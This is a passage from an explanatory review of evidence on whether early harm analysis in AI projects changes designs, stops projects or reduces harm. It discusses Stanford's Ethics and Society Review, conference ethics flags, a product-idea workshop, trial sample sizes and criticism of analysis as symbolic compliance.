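Without such experiments, nobody can tell whether early analysis causes design changes. If 30 of 50 teams that analyse harms early change their designs, compared with 15 of 50 teams that don't, the analysis might have doubled the number of teams that changed their designs. But teams that choose to do it may also have more time, a stricter regulator or a more careful manager, and might have changed their designs anyway.

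The trend over time has a similar weakness, because people who agree to an interview about responsible AI may care about it more than their colleagues do, and by 2025 they probably knew which answers would sound good. The review supports the claim that more practitioners report considering harms early, but it can't show that their products became safer as a result. It also provides little evidence about frontier labs, because most of the studies concern older kinds of machine learning.

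### Four outcomes a study could measure

Asking whether harm analysis "works" can mean at least four things. In the case of HEROS, the fictional hospital system, they would be:

1. **More harms listed.** The team notices that the system may predict misleadingly short stays for poorer patients.
2. **A changed design.** The admissions screen shows the number of free beds instead of a prediction.
3. **A stopped project.** The hospital decides not to build the system.
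4. **Fewer people harmed.** Fewer patients lose a bed too early.

People mostly care about the first three of these outcomes as ways to reach the fourth, but achieving one doesn't guarantee the next. A longer list may contain only trivial harms, a new design can introduce a new problem, and cancelling a good project can hurt the people it would have helped. Most of the studies in the review record practitioners' accounts and don't measure any of these outcomes.

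### Longer lists of harms

The evidence is strongest for the most basic effect, helping people list more harms. User studies of anticipation tools such as Farsight had already found that software can do this. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* went further by testing a tool mainly on practitioners with no particular commitment to responsible AI, who may be less likely to volunteer for such studies.

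The 29 participants read AI-written stories about systems going wrong. Some got ordinary stories, and others got ones designed to be concrete, severe and surprising. In one surprising story, maintenance software learns that hardly anyone uses an office building's accessible lift and keeps delaying its repairs, until a disabled employee is trapped inside for hours. People who read the surprising stories spent about ten times as long identifying harms as the comparison group, and added five times as many new categories of harm.

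This is good evidence that a vivid example can get an indifferent engineer to think. The study measured what people wrote and how they reflected during a session, so it can't show whether anyone later changed a product.

### Changed designs at Stanford

Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) evaluated the first year of Stanford's Ethics and Society Review. Researchers who applied to a large AI funding programme had to submit a statement, often about a page long, describing their project's risks to society as a whole, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. They also had to explain which principles would reduce those risks and how they had built those principles into their design. The organisers added this second requirement because early applicants had tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

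The programme first judged proposals on their merits and chose the ones it wanted to fund. At least two academics from different fields then read each chosen proposal and its statement, and either cleared it or asked for a response. The programme released no money until this review was finished, but it kept the final decision.

In the first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It sent back all six large ones and 10 of the 35 smaller ones (29%), three of them more than once. It eventually supported all 41.

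The process found harms that the applicants had missed. Panellists raised new issues on 26 of the 35 smaller projects, most often about harm to particular groups. The effect on designs is less clear. In a survey, 58% of respondents said the process had influenced their project's design. However, nobody from 12 of the 35 projects answered, and if those teams saw no influence, the figure would be nearer 40%.

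The interviews help clarify what "influenced" meant. Of the 16 researchers, four could name a specific change they had made, six expected changes but were at too early a stage to identify any, and five saw no effect. The last said the review could have made a difference, but although it took place before funding, the team had already collected the data that concerned the panel.

Two of the four described significant changes. One engineering team studying well-being in buildings made privacy its leading research question after the panel reacted strongly. Other projects made narrower commitments. A group developing AI tutors had to explain how its system would avoid replacing teachers, and promised to design it assuming a teacher would be in the room.

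Some commitments were weak. One team planned a sensor that detects stress at work, and recognised that oppressive employers or repressive governments could misuse it. In its statement, the team said only that it would take privacy and user control seriously, so the panel asked which design features would address the risks. The team eventually promised to explain the sensor's privacy protections in its papers, and the panel accepted this. Such papers might influence other researchers, but they wouldn't stop an employer from building a version without the protections.

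Bernstein and colleagues had no comparison group and no record of what applicants thought about ethics beforehand. A few participants had chosen this programme because it included the review. The organisers were also evaluating their own project, although they had outsiders conduct the interviews.

By November 2024, the review had covered more than 160 proposals and $67 million in research funds, according to Stanford HAI (2024), the university's institute for human-centred AI. One team wanted to build a tool to predict which new chemicals would be toxic, and realised that someone could use it to design poisons. The team offered to publicise the intended uses and monitor how people used the tool, but the reviewers asked for more. The researchers consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate, and went back to the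 reviewers for help. The reviewers then began to develop a framework for preventing misuse of AI in biomedicine.

If the possible safeguards aren't good enough for the level of risk, the reviewers tell the funder that the benefits don't outweigh the risks. Stanford HAI gives no figure for how often this has happened, so it is unclear whether it ever has.

### What happens when reviewers lose their leverage

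Nishi and colleagues also studied the second rung, comparing versions of papers instead of relying on researchers' opinions of their own work. As described earlier, only 17% of the resubmitted papers changed the data, methods or procedures that a reviewer had flagged. To find out why, Nishi and colleagues read the full review histories of 25 papers and interviewed three researchers.

Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped them after the paper was rejected. In most of these cases, only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern, and the next conference's reviewers might not notice it. One researcher said peer review was "mostly to filter out papers". Nishi and colleagues want researchers to confidentially disclose earlier ethics flags whenever they resubmit a paper.

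Stanford's 58% comes from people who felt that a review had influenced them, while this 17% comes from changes that outsiders could find in a paper. The Stanford figure might have been much lower if someone had checked those projects in the same way, so the gap doesn't show that early review works more than three times as well.

Stanford's panel had more leverage than a conference reviewer. A reviewer loses all influence when the paper is rejected, but the panel could delay funding, and it planned to check researchers' commitments again in each project's annual report to the funder. An organisation that wants researchers to keep their commitments probably needs both an early review and a scheduled follow-up.

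### Choosing between ideas

*Making the Right Thing* tested whether teams could reject a bad idea before anyone built it. Fifteen professionals, in four teams, imagined that they worked for an educational technology company and considered six AI products. Each person answered 15 questions about an idea's value, feasibility, costs and possible harms. The team then placed the idea on a grid of risk against benefit. The workshop took 90 minutes.

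All four teams rated the same two ideas high-risk and low-benefit. One was a system that would grade teachers using classroom video, test scores and other data, and the other would watch students' faces and eye movements for signs of cheating. Teams agreed quickly about risks but argued about benefits, often asking who would receive them. They rejected the teacher-grading system even though it could help the administrators who would use it, because the harm would fall on teachers, who would neither buy nor use it.

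The teams also tried to rescue weaker ideas. One participant suggested selling an automatic essay grader as an exam preparation tool, and another suggested that it show teachers example essays for comparison instead of a score. Nearly all these changes affected the business side rather than the technology. Such changes are easy at this stage because nobody has built anything for the original customer.

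The agreement between teams is encouraging, but the two ideas they rejected may have been obviously risky. The researchers wrote the high-risk ideas using a database of real incidents. Every group used the questions and the grid, so the participants might have rejected the same two ideas after a short discussion without them. They also had nothing to lose by rejecting an idea, since the company was fictional and the ideas weren't their own.

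Most participants said they had no say in which new products their real employers developed. The few who had a say said board members or investors often overrode the final choice in favour of more ambitious and riskier ideas. A good method for choosing between ideas won't change what a company builds if the people who use it don't make the decision.

### Fewer people harmed

None of these studies measured the fourth outcome. Züger, State and Winter (2026) point out in *Impact Matters!* that even many projects promoted as AI "for good" lack an evaluation of their actual effects. They propose an interview-based audit of a project's goals, governance, data and social, environmental and economic impacts. Such an audit could help establish how a finished system affected people. To find out whether early analysis made a difference, researchers would also have to audit similar systems whose developers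 had skipped it.

They would need a lot of systems, because serious harm is fairly rare. A standard formula gives the approximate number of projects needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference, at the usual 5% significance level:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Suppose 5% of projects seriously harm someone and early analysis halves this to 2.5%. A trial comparing projects with and without early analysis would need about 900 projects in each group, and the researchers would have to follow them for years.

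A trial of design changes could be much smaller. If 30% of teams made a substantial change without a review and 50% did so with one, about 90 projects in each group would be enough. The total of 180 isn't far above the number Stanford reviewed in five years. A funder could randomly assign projects to be reviewed either before they start or a year later. Independent experts could compare the two groups' designs just before the later reviews. Some risky projects would go unreviewed for a year, so the funder should probably exclude the most dangerous ones from the trial.

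| Evidence | Highest outcome studied | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Most studies reviewed by Deng and colleagues | None directly | Usually none |
| *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* | More harms listed | People who read ordinary stories |
| Bernstein and colleagues | Changed designs, mostly as reported by the researchers | None |
| Nishi and colleagues | Changed designs, as seen in papers | The same project before the ethics flag |
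| *Making the Right Thing* | Rejected ideas, in a simulation | Other teams using the same method |
| The two studies of abandoned systems | Stopped projects | None, and they didn't test whether early analysis led to the stops |

### Is it only paperwork?

Critics argue that harm analysis can be worse than useless, because a company can decide to build something, fill in a form afterwards, and point to the form as proof that it acted responsibly. Deng and colleagues call this "symbolic compliance" and trace the idea to Lauren Edelman's work on American employment law. Employers responded to vague laws against discrimination by setting up personnel procedures. Courts came to treat the procedures as evidence that a company had tried to obey the law, even if it treated its workers no better. Ari Waldman later described the same pattern in privacy law.

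There is direct evidence of this in AI, although it comes from one technology organisation. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, researchers spent about 22 hours observing meetings and working sessions there in 2023. The organisation's committed governance team had written templates and training materials, but one data scientist skipped the sections on fairness and validation, and a developer said she would use the assessment templates only if she had to. Another team filled them in retrospectively, solely to show clients that it had complied. The researchers couldn't record the meetings and relied on notes, but these are fairly clear examples of what the critics describe.

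Defenders reply that even a weak procedure makes it easier to object. An engineer worried about a product can point to a question on the form that somebody has to answer, which is easier than raising the subject alone. In several of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, practitioners used existing or expected regulation to persuade managers to pay for this work. Some companies created policies and jobs before a law took effect. These findings show that rules can help people get money and staff, but not that the products changed.

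Stanford's review offers some support for the defenders. One researcher said the team had spent two hours thinking of bad uses for its technology because it didn't want to look careless in front of the panel. Among researchers whose proposals the panel didn't send back, 37% said they would take part again only if they had to, so a voluntary process would presumably have missed many of them. All the researchers whose proposals the panel did send back said they would take part voluntarily next time, although having just received a grant may have made their answers more favorable.

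Environmental law shows how a required analysis can help outsiders stop a project. The US National Environmental Policy Act makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of major projects, but doesn't make them choose the least harmful option. Opponents have still persuaded courts to halt projects because the agency's study was inadequate. They can also use this tactic to delay projects with environmental benefits, such as wind farms. In 2025 the Supreme Court made such challenges harder by telling judges to defer more to agencies. The tactic depends on outsiders being able to read the study and take the agency to court.

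Outsiders get neither of these from most companies' internal assessments. Missouri's home-care algorithm is a public-sector exception. Critics could test the plan only because the state had published it. A client who receives a completed template may be unable to tell whether the team wrote it after finishing the product. Clients could ask for dated versions and for one example of a decision that the assessment changed. Deng and colleagues similarly recommend that regulators ask companies to justify their trade-offs and show how they acted on the risks they found, instead of demanding longer reports.
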